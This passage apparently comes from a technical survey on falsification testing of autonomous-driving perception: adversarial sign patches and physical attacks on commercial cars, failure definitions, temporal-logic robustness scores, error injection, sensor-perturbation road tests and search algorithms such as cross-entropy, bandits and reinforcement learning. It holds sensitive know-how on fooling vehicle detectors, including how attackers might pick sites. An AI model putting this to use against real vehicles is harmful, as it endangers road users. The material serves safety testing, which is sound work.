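Yuan and Zhang describe the overall match as 99.3% consistent, but that figure compares two averages, in which errors can cancel out. Across the eight groups, the splatting version was off by 6 points on average and the pasted pattern by 19. The pasted pattern was least accurate at close range and steep angles, where it still showed a clear front view, unlike a real patch.

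Beyond 3 metres, the splatting version overstated success by 15 to 17 points. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so nearly all views from a moving car are in this less accurate range. Yuan and Zhang attribute the error to the object's small size in the image and to mistakes in the reconstruction or camera position. They say they focus their later analysis on near and medium distances. That analysis includes 28 scenes with roadside signs from Waymo's public driving dataset, and a car's camera rarely sees such signs from within 3 metres. The physical comparison also used an image classifier, which names the main object in a picture, while the Waymo tests used object detectors.

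In the Waymo scenes, the patch lost its effect more quickly as the view changed than it did on objects in another dataset. The loss was lopsided because a car passes a sign on one side. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR failed in different views, so a patch that fools one detector in a given view may not fool the other. The rendering left out changes in lighting and weather, motion blur, reflections and printing errors.

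### Commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found a much lower success rate in a broader test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, of four recent car models from top-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, computed them against two public detectors and tried them on stop signs and speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, in afternoon sun of 25,000 to 30,000 lux.

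The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks to networks other than the one used to compute them. Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the difference, since the reproduced attacks succeeded against their own target networks in 60% to 99% of cases, about as often as the originals or more.

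Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs is one reason. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in the system for at least a minute, until the car had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the car has 40 independent chances to detect the sign and one detection is enough, a pattern with a 95% probability of hiding the sign each time hides it for the whole approach only 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). A pattern with a 5% probability of creating a false sign each time would succeed in 87% of approaches.

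But memory can't account for all of the results. The car that the two attacks fooled has this memory, and the one car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones used to compute the patterns may matter as much. The low speed also favours the cars, because a car covering the 50 metres to the sign has 22 seconds to detect it at least once at 5 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

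### What the tests assume about the attacker

Wong et al. and Nesti et al. give the attacker full access to the network's weights. This is a sensible worst case for a manufacturer, whose weights might leak, but it overstates what an outsider can do. In the tests on commercial cars, the attacker worked only with public networks, so the low success rate doesn't show what someone with the manufacturer's own network could achieve.

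Other assumptions also make attacks look stronger than they might be in practice. The simulated patch stays clean and flat in its intended position, and nobody removes it. Wong and colleagues don't require the patch to be inconspicuous, because no human is driving. That is reasonable for a driverless taxi but less so for a car whose driver is expected to watch the road. Systems that compare the camera with lidar or radar may be harder to fool, and none of these closed-loop tests included them.

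The tests can also understate the risk. The experimenters chose the sites, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences that Nesti and colleagues tested. A real attacker could try several sites and use the best one. If a patch works in 5% of approaches at nine sites and in 80% at a tenth, the average over the sites is 12.5%, but an attacker who tried them all could succeed in 80% of approaches.

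## Deciding what counts as a failure: perception errors and driving errors

In the emergency-braking example, a run fails when the test car touches the stopped car. The tester could instead count a failure whenever the detector misses the stopped car in an image, whatever the test car then does. Checking this takes much less computation, because it needs one rendered image and the stopped car's true position instead of a simulation of the whole drive. Changing the definition of failure also leads the search to different scenes.

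### Requirements for the detector

A detector draws a box around each object it reports. Testers usually compare this box with the true one by their overlap, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At 40 metres the stopped car is about 29 pixels wide. A box of the right size that sits 5 pixels too far to the right has an overlap of 24/34, or 0.71. If the shift is 10 pixels, the overlap is 19/39, or 0.49. Many benchmarks require an overlap of at least 0.5, so they would count the car as missed even though the detector reported something in nearly the right place.

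Overlap gives the same score to a box that places the car a metre too close and one that places it a metre too far away, but only the second delays braking. *USC* (2022) therefore proposes requiring 3D detectors to predict boxes that cover the whole object. A detector could meet this requirement by putting every box directly in front of the vehicle, so *USC* uses it alongside accuracy measures.

The first stable detection distance is the distance from which the detector reports the object in every frame for the rest of the approach. A single correct detection is of little use if the detector loses the car in the next frame. If the detector reports the stopped car at 38 metres, loses it at 34 and reports it in every frame from 22 metres onwards, the first stable detection distance is 22 metres.

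Whether 22 metres is enough depends on the vehicle. At 50 km/h, a car with a delay of half a second and braking of 8 m/s² stops in 19 metres, so the detector passes. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) assumes a reaction time of one second and braking of 5 m/s². With those values, the car needs 33 metres and the same detector fails by 11 metres. *LSM* (2024) sets a similar requirement for lane detection and adds a 10% margin to the stopping distance.

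### Errors that make no difference

Many perception errors have no effect on the drive. In the braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, the image classifier Inception-v3 failed to recognise a car 4.88 metres ahead. The braking system relied on radar at that range, so a correct classification would not have changed the outcome, which was a crash at every starting speed between 4 and 40 mph.

Tracking software also hides short misses, as in the stop-sign simulations. In the system that *The missing link* (2021) describes, the tracker drops an object only after the lidar detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, or 0.9 seconds. The car travels 10 metres in that time at its top speed of 40 km/h.

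A car can also tolerate some error in estimated distance. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), the car brakes when the estimated distance falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 20 metres and the car needs 12 to stop, the estimate can be up to 8 metres too long without causing a crash.

Some researchers try to make the perception measure reflect how much each error matters for driving. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course, and the time left before a collision. This removes distant parked cars from the score, but the tester has to choose the distance and time limits, and the weights don't account for what the tracker and brakes will do.

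Harmless errors are a practical problem for a search. Suppose that in 5% of scenes, the detector in the running example misses the stopped car for a single frame, with no effect on braking. A random search for missed frames would return about fifty of these harmless scenes for every scene that ends in a crash.

### Requirements for the vehicle

Testers often write requirements for the whole vehicle in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities must behave over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, for example "the gap is greater than 1 metre". *Always* requires a statement to hold at every moment of an interval, *eventually* requires it to hold at one or more moments, and *until* requires one statement to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Testers can nest these operators to write rules such as "whenever the gap falls below 20 metres, the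 brakes come on within half a second".

Every such formula also has a robustness score. For a requirement that a quantity f(x) be at least μ, the score is f(x) − μ, as *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines it. The scores of longer formulas follow from fixed rules:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
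| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest score of A in the interval |

Take the requirement that the gap to the car ahead must always exceed 1 metre, and a run with recorded gaps of 12, 7, 3 and 0.5 metres. Subtracting 1 from each gives 11, 6, 2 and −0.5. The score is the smallest of these:

ρ = min(12 − 1, 7 − 1, 3 − 1, 0.5 − 1) = −0.5.

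The run violates the requirement by half a metre, although the cars never touched. If the requirement were only that the gap stay above zero, the same run would pass with a score of +0.5.

The minimum makes the score easy to interpret, but the score then depends only on the worst moment. Averaging the four values would give +4.6 and hide the violation, so an average-based score has to preserve the sign in some other way. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) combines arithmetic and geometric means and claims that this gives a better score for falsification.

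The choice of units can also misdirect the search. Suppose a run must keep the gap above 1 metre and the speed below 50 km/h, and it reaches a smallest gap of 1.2 metres and a top speed of 49 km/h. The scores are 0.2 for the gap and 1 for the speed, and the lower score, here the gap, determines the result. If the tester had recorded the gap in centimetres, the scores would be 20 and 1, and the search would try to make the car speed instead of bringing it closer to the obstacle. Testers avoid this by dividing each score by a typical value of the quantity it measures.

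The score can also stop changing as a violation gets worse. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, wrote 19 driving rules as formulas or cost functions and gave each a measure of how badly a run violates it. For the rule that the vehicle must stay on the drivable area, the measure includes the area of the vehicle outside it. That area stops growing once the whole vehicle has left the road, so they added a term for the distance from the road. For collisions they used the kinetic energy lost, which separates a light touch from a crash at full speed, whereas the distance between the vehicle and what it hit would be zero in both cases.

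They also compared scoring the distance to other vehicles by the largest violation with scoring it by the sum of all violations. A run that comes 0.5 metres too close in one time step scores worse on the first measure than a run that comes 0.2 metres too close in ten steps, but better on the second (0.5 against 2). A search for the worst run would therefore return different scenes depending on the measure.

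Breaking a driving rule is sometimes the right decision. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. A search that checked only the lane rule would report this as a failure. They therefore rank the rules by priority and give each broken rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with a lower priority. In their example, a collision has a weight of 8 and the other three rules have weights of 4, 1 and 1. A run that breaks all three to avoid a collision therefore still scores better than one that only collides.

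### Searching only where perception matters

Closed-loop runs take a lot of computation, and most perception errors are harmless. Compositional falsification therefore analyses the vehicle before the perception model. In the braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, the first step identified the region of uncertainty, the starting conditions that were safe with a perfect classifier but unsafe with one that was always wrong. The search for misclassified images then only has to cover this region.

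Suppose the car in the running example also has a radar that never misses an obstacle within 15 metres, and the tester varies the starting speed from 30 to 90 km/h. If the camera detects nothing, the car brakes at 15 metres. Decelerating at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop from speeds up to √(2 × 8 × 15) = 15.5 metres per second, or 56 km/h. With a perfect camera, it brakes at once, from 40.5 metres, and can stop from up to 92 km/h. The region of uncertainty therefore runs from 56 to 90 km/h. At the original 50 km/h, no missed detection could cause a crash, so a search for crashes at that speed would find none.

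This analysis also turns the vehicle requirement into one for the detector. At 70 km/h the car needs 23.6 metres to stop, so the detector has to find the stopped car ahead before the gap shrinks to that distance. Until the first detection, the moving car keeps its speed, so the images don't depend on the software. The tester can search for scenes in which the detector misses the stopped car in every image before the gap reaches 23.6 metres, without simulating the brakes.

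A final step runs the full system on each candidate, because the earlier steps are approximate and some candidates turn out to be harmless, as in the braking study.

The method assumes that the worst case is a detector that is always wrong. This is plausible for a braking system that only has to detect an obstacle, but in denser traffic a car may do worse with a detector that is wrong some of the time or that reports vehicles that don't exist.

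### Inserting errors into the detector's output

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this more directly. They changed the list of vehicles that perception passes to the driving software, which shows the effect of an error without any need to know which sensor or network caused it. Their simulated car had to cross a road on which five other vehicles had the right of way. They ran 8,695 simulations without inserted errors and 9,661 with them. The table gives the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) as a multiple of the odds without inserted errors:

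| Inserted error | Collision odds |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region on the left | 4.92 |
| Rotated directions | 2.52 |
| Vehicle that doesn't exist | 2.23 |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 |
| Distances wrong by a constant factor | 1.46 (no clear effect) |

The details of each error mattered more than these averages suggest. Traffic came from the left, and rotating the perceived directions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while rotating them to the left had no clear effect. Hiding the third vehicle in the queue, or replacing it with a false one, reduced the odds to 0.24 times their normal value. An error can make a particular run safer, so a detector that gets everything wrong isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

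Nascimento and colleagues also measured the smallest distance to another vehicle, which averaged 8.62 metres without inserted errors. They report that the errors reduced it by 1.60 metres, and that inserting wrong distances reduced it significantly without a clear effect on collisions. Their numbers make this second result doubtful. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once, at the start of the run, whether the error would occur, with probabilities from 1% to 50%. The error occurred in 18% of these runs on average, yet the average distance over all of them fell by 1.73 metres. The distance in each affected run would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the 8.62-metre average without errors, so something else must have differed between the two sets of simulations.

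The collision figures are more believable because they rise with the probability of the error, from no clear effect at 1% and 5% to 8.53 times the odds at 50%. But they come from one intersection and a simple planner that looks for gaps in traffic, and the experimenters chose how often errors occurred rather than fitting a statistical model to the mistakes of a real detector.

### Filters on simulated and real drives

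Another way to cause perception errors is to alter the sensor data. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) presents a tool with 38 static image filters, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, as well as moving overlays and filters that target the parts of the image the network relies on most. Offline, the tool alters stored images and compares the network's output with the correct output or with its output on the unaltered image. It can also alter a simulator's camera stream while the car drives, in which case a failure is a collision or a departure from the lane.

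Three people set the tool's maximum strength for each static filter just below the point where they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. This avoids blaming a network for failing on images that no person could use. Requirements for the vehicle are stricter than those for the network, because a car that can't see still has to slow down or stop.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested such filters on a real Volkswagen Passat. They used 72 perturbations, 41 for camera images and 31 for lidar point clouds, on two driving systems. One was a network modelled on DAVE-2, the camera-based steering network from the Munich experiment. The other was Autoware Mini, which groups lidar points into objects and plans a path around them.

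The first stage ran offline on a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds. For the camera network, the researchers measured the average squared change in the steering angle that each filter caused. For the lidar system, they counted how many of the original detections remained. The second stage replayed the recording on the car's computers to check whether each filter could process an image within 33 milliseconds or a point cloud within 200 milliseconds. Five camera filters were too slow on average, and 11 lidar filters were too slow at their slowest setting. Two lidar snow models that removed more than half of the detections took 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud, so the researchers never drove with them. They wrote faster approximations of the weather effects instead.

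In the third stage, the car drove on a 450-metre public street at 20 km/h while the software altered the live sensor data. The street had three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. The researchers started each filter at its highest strength and reduced it only after a failure. Besides collisions and lane departures, they counted as failures steering too little or too much in a curve, and steering too erratic to start the run.

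These examples show how far the offline and road results could diverge. The offline figures are averages over all strengths, and the road results are for the highest strength:

| Filter | Offline result | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | Squared error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Camera: pixelation | Squared error 0.10 | Steered too far after 72% of the route |
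| Camera: raindrops | Squared error 0.80 | Finished |
| Camera: histogram equalization | Squared error 0.65 | Finished, with unsteady steering |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Collision |
| Lidar: random loss of points | 74% of detections kept | Finished |
| Lidar: fewer laser beams | 75% of detections kept | Collision |

An error of 0.10 corresponds to about 18 degrees at the steering wheel, and 0.80 to about 51 degrees. Impulse noise caused a failure at all three strengths, although the system kept nearly all of its detections in offline tests.

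Offline results gave some indication of which filters would cause failures on the road. Simulated snowflakes caused the largest offline error, and the car failed at four of their five strengths. Across the camera filters, offline error and road failures had a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For lost lidar detections, the correlation was 0.40. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found no overlap between the five worst camera filter settings offline and the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 119 road runs amount to about one per setting, so many settings tie for the worst failure rate.

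Two observations help explain the mismatch. Camera failures clustered in five places, three of them in the middle of the route, and many happened in curves or beside parked cars. An average over the whole recording gives an error on a straight stretch the same weight as one in a curve. With lidar, the system detected nearby vehicles in an average of at least 94% of frames in completed runs, but the detections sometimes disappeared and reappeared. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that these gaps kept the planner from settling on a path, and that even a brief miss could cause a collision.

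With so few runs, some of the results may be chance. The camera network completed all three of its drives without a filter, but it might still fail occasionally for other reasons. If it failed in one run out of twenty, about six of the 119 road runs would end in failures that the filters didn't cause. Starting at the highest strength can also miss failures. For one filter, which draws the edges of objects, the offline error fell as the strength increased, so the car finished the route at the strength with the lowest offline error.

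The study covers one car, two driving systems and one street, and the camera network was trained on that same street. Late detections matter less at the low test speed, because a car at 20 km/h can brake to a stop in about 2 metres. Like the corruption benchmarks, the filters change the sensors' output rather than the scene, so the results don't show how either system would respond to altered scenes.

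The researchers also drove the camera network in real adverse conditions, with a wet road, mud or raindrops on the windscreen, and sun glare, and it failed in 11 of 12 runs. It failed all three runs with real raindrops, although it had completed its run with the strongest raindrop filter. The real-weather runs used a longer part of the street, so the comparison isn't exact, but a tester who relied on the filter would have expected the car to cope with rain. The glare filter matched real conditions better: the car failed with it at three strengths and collided in all three runs in real sun. A second version of the network, trained further on filtered images, completed all 12 runs in the same real conditions.

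## Search algorithms that look for failing scenes

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and Verifai*, note that a single simulation can take a minute or more. The emergency-braking example needs a thousand random runs on average to produce its first failure, which takes almost 17 hours at one minute per run. How much a guided sampler can shorten that wait depends on which information it keeps from earlier runs and how it uses that information to choose the next scene.

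### Random draws and Halton sequences

Uniform random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier runs, so a flat score doesn't hinder it and any number of machines can work in parallel. Extra parameters that have no effect on the failure don't increase the expected number of runs. But if a fifth parameter, such as cloud cover, also had to lie in one particular tenth of its range, the failing share would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the first failure would take 10,000 runs on average.

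Random points leave some areas empty and crowd others. A Halton sequence spreads its points more evenly and requires storing only a counter. The first parameter of scene number i is i written in base 2, with its digits reversed and placed after the point, which gives the values 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. The next parameters use bases 3, 5 and 7 in the same way. In the running example, with the parameters ordered as sun elevation, brightness, wetness and offset, the first failing scene is number 224 (sun at 0.8 degrees, brightness 0.92, wetness 0.99). Random sampling has a 20% chance of finding a failure that early. Finding this one so early is partly luck, since the next failing scene is number 1,664.

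Halton sequences cover the parameter space poorly when there are many parameters. The 19th and 20th parameters use bases 67 and 71, so their values rise together from near 0 to near 1 over the first 66 scenes, and none of those scenes combines a low value of one with a high value of the other. Testers can scramble the digits to break this pattern.

### Cross-entropy on the emergency-braking example

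The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over scenes. In each round it draws a batch of scenes from the distribution, keeps the lowest-scoring ones and refits the distribution to them. For the running example, the distribution can be a box within which every scene is equally likely. Suppose the score of a run is

s = max( (elevation − 1.5)/28.5, (0.9 − brightness)/0.9, (0.8 − wetness)/0.8 ).

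Each term measures how far one parameter is from its failing range, and s is negative only if all three parameters are inside their ranges. A sun at 12 degrees, brightness of 0.6 and wetness of 0.9 give terms of 0.37, 0.33 and −0.13, so s is 0.37, the largest of the three. The tester doesn't know the formula and sees only s.

If the search keeps the lowest-scoring 10%, it keeps every scene with s below about 0.395. Those scenes fill a box that contains the whole failing region, so the failing share rises tenfold:

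| Round | Scenes drawn from | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole scene space | 0.1% |
| 2 | Elevation below 12.8, brightness above 0.54, wetness above 0.48 | 1% |
| 3 | Elevation below 4.9, brightness above 0.79, wetness above 0.70 | 10% |
| 4 | Elevation below 1.5, brightness above 0.9, wetness above 0.8 | 100% |

With 100 runs per round, the search almost certainly finds a failure within three rounds, whereas 300 random runs would have a 26% chance of finding one.

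These boxes are idealised. The search keeps only ten scenes from 100 runs, and if their sun elevations are random between 0 and 12.8 degrees, the lowest averages about 1.2 degrees. A box drawn tightly around them would cut off most of the failing strip below 1.5 degrees. Extending the box by a tenth of its width on each side roughly corrects the error.

A pass/fail score gives no such guidance. A first round of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no failure, in which case all the scores are equal. The "lowest ten" are then arbitrary scenes, and refitting to them moves the box at random, possibly away from the failing corner. Until a failure turns up by chance, the search does no better than random sampling. Testers can often choose a more informative score, such as the distance at which the detector first reports the obstacle, which may vary from scene to scene even if the car always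 stops with the same margin.

The search can also settle on one failing region and miss another. Suppose the braking system also failed on every black car (brightness below 0.01) in any light, but worked normally at a brightness of 0.02. This second region fills 1% of the scene space, ten times as much as the first. A first round of 100 scenes has a 37% chance of missing it. The refit then removes all cars with a brightness below 0.54, so no later round can include a black one. The tester would find hundreds of failures, all with pale cars in low sun. Drawing a tenth of each round's scenes from the whole space would bring in a black car about once every ten rounds.

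The method can easily handle discrete choices by keeping a probability for each option, but combinations are harder. If each parameter has its own distribution, the search can't represent a pattern such as "pale cars on wet roads and black cars on dry ones", and it will waste half its runs on pale cars on dry roads and black cars on wet ones.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to every scene tried so far and its score. The model predicts the score of any untried scene and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop that follows a few random runs. A rule called the acquisition function picks the most promising scene, the simulator runs it, and the model is refitted with the result.

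A common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from each scene's predicted score and picks the scene with the lowest result. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for one scene, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.4 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.2. The results are 0.2 and 0.0, so the search tries the second scene although its predicted score is higher.

Bayesian optimization suits slow simulators because it makes good use of each run. Its model of the score can also treat part of the variation as noise, which helps when the simulator gives different results for the same scene. But Karunakaran and colleagues mention a limit on the number of parameters. The model predicts a score from nearby scenes, and with 20 parameters almost every new scene is far from all the earlier ones. Parameters such as the type of car are awkward because there is no obvious distance between a van and a coupé. If the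 score is flat, the model predicts the same value everywhere, so the search chooses new scenes by uncertainty alone and spreads them out much as a Halton sequence does.

Other designs use a neural network for the predictions. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), Ben Abdessalem and colleagues pioneered this approach for driver-assistance systems, combining it with a search that optimizes several objectives.

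### VerifAI and its bandit sampler

VerifAI, the toolkit that found the undetected cones in front of an orange car, has four modules. The first defines the scene space, either from a Scenic program or from ranges and finite sets that the user combines into larger structures, such as an array of cars that each have a position and a heading. The second is a sampler, which picks scenes from this space. The third is a monitor, which accepts a temporal-logic formula or the user's own code. The fourth is an error table, which lists the counterexamples and has one column for each scene parameter.

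VerifAI runs separately from the simulator, sending it a scene over a network connection and getting back the recorded run. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internals, so users can connect many kinds of simulator. The 2019 version offered uniform random sampling, Halton sequences, simulated annealing, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a scene and, as the search goes on, accepts fewer and fewer of those that raise the score.

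The 2021 study by Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues added a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. The sampler divides the range of each parameter into N equal buckets and treats each bucket as a slot machine. It remembers how often it has visited each bucket and how many of those runs failed. For the next scene it picks, separately for each parameter, the bucket with the highest value of

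Q = μ + √((2/T) × ln t),

where μ is the share of runs in the bucket that failed, T the number of visits to the bucket and t the number of runs so far. It then draws a random value within the bucket. After 100 runs, a bucket with 5 failures in 20 visits has Q = 0.25 + 0.68 = 0.93. A bucket with no failures in 5 visits has Q = 1.36, so the sampler visits that one next.

The bandit learns only from failures, so a near miss counts the same as a safe run. In the running example with ten buckets per parameter, 1% of random runs in the lowest sun bucket fail. After 10,000 runs, the second term of Q is still about 0.14 in every bucket, much larger than a 0.01 difference in failure rate. By then the sampler would have visited the lowest sun bucket less than a quarter more often than the others. The bandit is better suited to scenarios where failures are common.

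Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues compared samplers on seven driving scenarios in CARLA, giving each 30 minutes. A run failed if the centre of the test car came within 5 metres of the centre of another vehicle. The bandit found more failures than the Halton sequence and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but its failing scenes were more varied than cross-entropy's.

They also ran five simulations at once, which raised the number of completed runs by a factor of 2.7 to 5.0, depending on the scenario. Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, measured a factor of 3.1 with five simulators and 1.5 with two. One reason the gain can be smaller than the number of simulators is that VerifAI still chooses the scenes one after another. With five simulations running, a guided sampler also has to choose each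 scene before it knows the results of the other four.

### Searching for several violations at once

ScenicRules turns the priorities of driving rules into weights, whereas VerifAI uses a rulebook, a graph in which an arrow from one requirement to another means that the first is more important. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane. A run that scores −0.5 on collisions and +0.2 on the lane counts as worse than one that scores +1 and −0.4. If the graph didn't connect these two requirements, neither run would count as worse, and the bandit would keep both to learn from. Whenever the bandit finds a failure worse than an earlier one, it deletes the counts for the earlier failure and steers its search towards the new one.

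Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues tested this at a junction with five other vehicles and a separate distance requirement for each. When the requirements were ranked by priority, the bandit found violations of four of the five with simulations run one at a time, and of all five with simulations run in parallel. Without a ranking, it found violations of three when run one at a time and four in parallel. They report one result for each setting, so a difference of one requirement could be chance.

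They then combined the five requirements into one, which counted a run as a failure only if it violated all five. Cross-entropy found no failures. This resembles the pass/fail problem in the running example. A run that violated four requirements counted as safe, so the sampler did not favor it over a run that violated none.

### VerifAI on Apollo

Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, used the toolkit on a full driving stack, Baidu's Apollo 6.0, in the LG SVL simulator. They wrote ten scenarios based on a report by the US road safety agency and ran each for 30 minutes with the Halton sampler and 30 minutes with the bandit. Each test completed 51 to 76 runs. The table shows how many of them violated the rule that the centres of two vehicles must stay at least 5 metres apart, for six of the ten scenarios:

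| Scenario | Halton | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel parking between cars | 51 of 51 | 52 of 52 |
| Following another car | 9 of 56 | 11 of 53 |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 30 of 76 | 47 of 53 |
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 54 of 61 | 50 of 60 |
| Oncoming car turns left across the path | 0 of 61 | 0 of 58 |
| Left turn with a crossing pedestrian | 5 of 60 | 0 of 58 |

The bandit was clearly better only in the scenario with the drifting car. In the left turn with a pedestrian, only the Halton sampler found violations. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues explain that in many scenarios the violations were spread fairly evenly over the scene space, so a guided search had no region to focus on. They also suspect that the bandit had too few runs to explore properly.

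The 5-metre rule probably inflates the counts. Two cars passing each other in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes have centres about 3.5 metres apart, and a car parking between others comes even closer, so many of the "violations" may be ordinary driving.

The tests revealed genuine faults in Apollo. It ran into the car in front, got stuck at stop signs and stopped well past the white line at junctions. It also ignored pedestrians although its display showed them. Sometimes it never received a route and barely moved from its start position. This last fault occurred at random, so it could not have been predicted from the scene parameters.

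### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and learns which ones lead to higher rewards. For falsification, the reward grows as the car gets closer to a violation. The agent can choose all the scene parameters before a run or control other road users during it.

Karunakaran and colleagues used the first design to test CARLA's emergency braking at a pedestrian crossing. Their agent was a neural network that output five parameters: the starting positions of the car and the pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed and acceleration, and the weather. The values they list for these parameters combine into 100,000 possible scenes. Over 4,000 runs, the agent learned to produce collisions with a pedestrian who walked slowly enough to stay outside the car's short field of view. From about run 2,000 onwards, its scenes were all similar, so roughly half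 the runs repeated one failure. The study didn't compare the agent with random search, so it doesn't show whether learning reduced the number of runs needed to find failures.

Changing the scene during a run is closer to what reinforcement learning was designed for than setting it beforehand. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) presented MORLOT, which adjusts the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian and the weather in small steps while the test car drives. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward of every action in every situation. There is a separate table for each of six requirements, such as staying in the lane or not hitting the pedestrian. The paper reported that MORLOT found significantly more violations than random search and several other search algorithms.

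Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with the same driving network, TransFuser, on the same three CARLA routes. They found a setting in the code that determined how the software detected violations. For MORLOT, it counted collisions reported by the simulator's sensors. In the default setting for the random baseline, it relied on the distance between objects, which usually stayed slightly above zero even when they collided. The table gives the average number of violations in four hours, over 20 repetitions:

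| Route | MORLOT | Random, collisions from sensors | Random, collisions from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT's advantage disappeared once both methods detected collisions in the same way. Giamattei and colleagues traced its failure to learn to two causes. MORLOT describes each situation by 19 numbers, most of them continuous, so it almost never encountered the same situation twice and its tables were of little use. It also concentrated on whichever remaining requirement had the highest reward. Once the easy requirements had been violated, that was often the rule against hitting static objects such as signs, which neither MORLOT nor the random baseline ever violated in these tests.

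Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, a method called DQN, which can generalise between similar situations. Its only goal was a collision between the test car and the vehicle ahead. DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random sampling on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. Its reward rose as the distance to the test car shrank, with a large bonus for a collision. On the left turn, the agent learned to steer the vehicle ahead back towards the test car, which earned a steady reward but rarely led to a collision.

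Most of the collisions happened because the agent drove the vehicle ahead into a roadside obstacle, leaving its tail sticking out into the lane, and TransFuser failed to avoid it. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how many different faults a search has found. Adaptive stress testing uses similar agents but looks for the most likely failures.

### Gradients through the renderer

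All the samplers so far treat the simulator as a black box. A differentiable renderer calculates how each pixel would change if a scene parameter changed slightly. Combining this with the detector's gradient shows how the detector's score changes with each parameter. The search keeps only the current scene and moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the score. MIRAGE, the attack on road-map networks described earlier, did this through an image generator instead of a renderer.

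In the running example, a search that starts with the sun at 15 degrees and brightness and wetness at 0.5 has terms of 0.47, 0.44 and 0.38. Only the largest term affects the score, so each step changes one parameter. If each step lowers the largest term by 0.05, the search reaches the failing region after 27 steps. Without a differentiable renderer, the tester could estimate the gradient by rerunning the simulation with each of the four parameters slightly changed, which takes five runs per step, or 135 runs in total.

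Gradient-based search needs access to the detector's weights, and every step from the scene parameters to the score must be differentiable. Gradients don't exist for discrete choices, and in an ordinary mesh renderer they are unreliable at the edges of objects, where a pixel switches abruptly from car to road. Where the score is flat, the gradient is zero and gives no direction to search in. In a closed-loop test, the gradient also has to be computed back through every frame and the vehicle's physics. Dreossi and colleagues listed search methods from adversarial machine learning as a future addition to VerifAI, whose samplers don't use gradients of the simulator.

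### When guidance beat random sampling

Guidance has helped most when failures were rare and the space had several parameters. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) used tested scenes to map the dangerous regions of a scene space. Maps based on scenes from an optimisation search were better than maps based on random scenes, especially with four parameters. In that case, the map based on random scenes scored only 0.029, where 1 is a perfect map, because those scenes included almost no dangerous ones. A thousand random runs in the running example would have the same problem, since they contain one failure on average, which is too few to outline a region.

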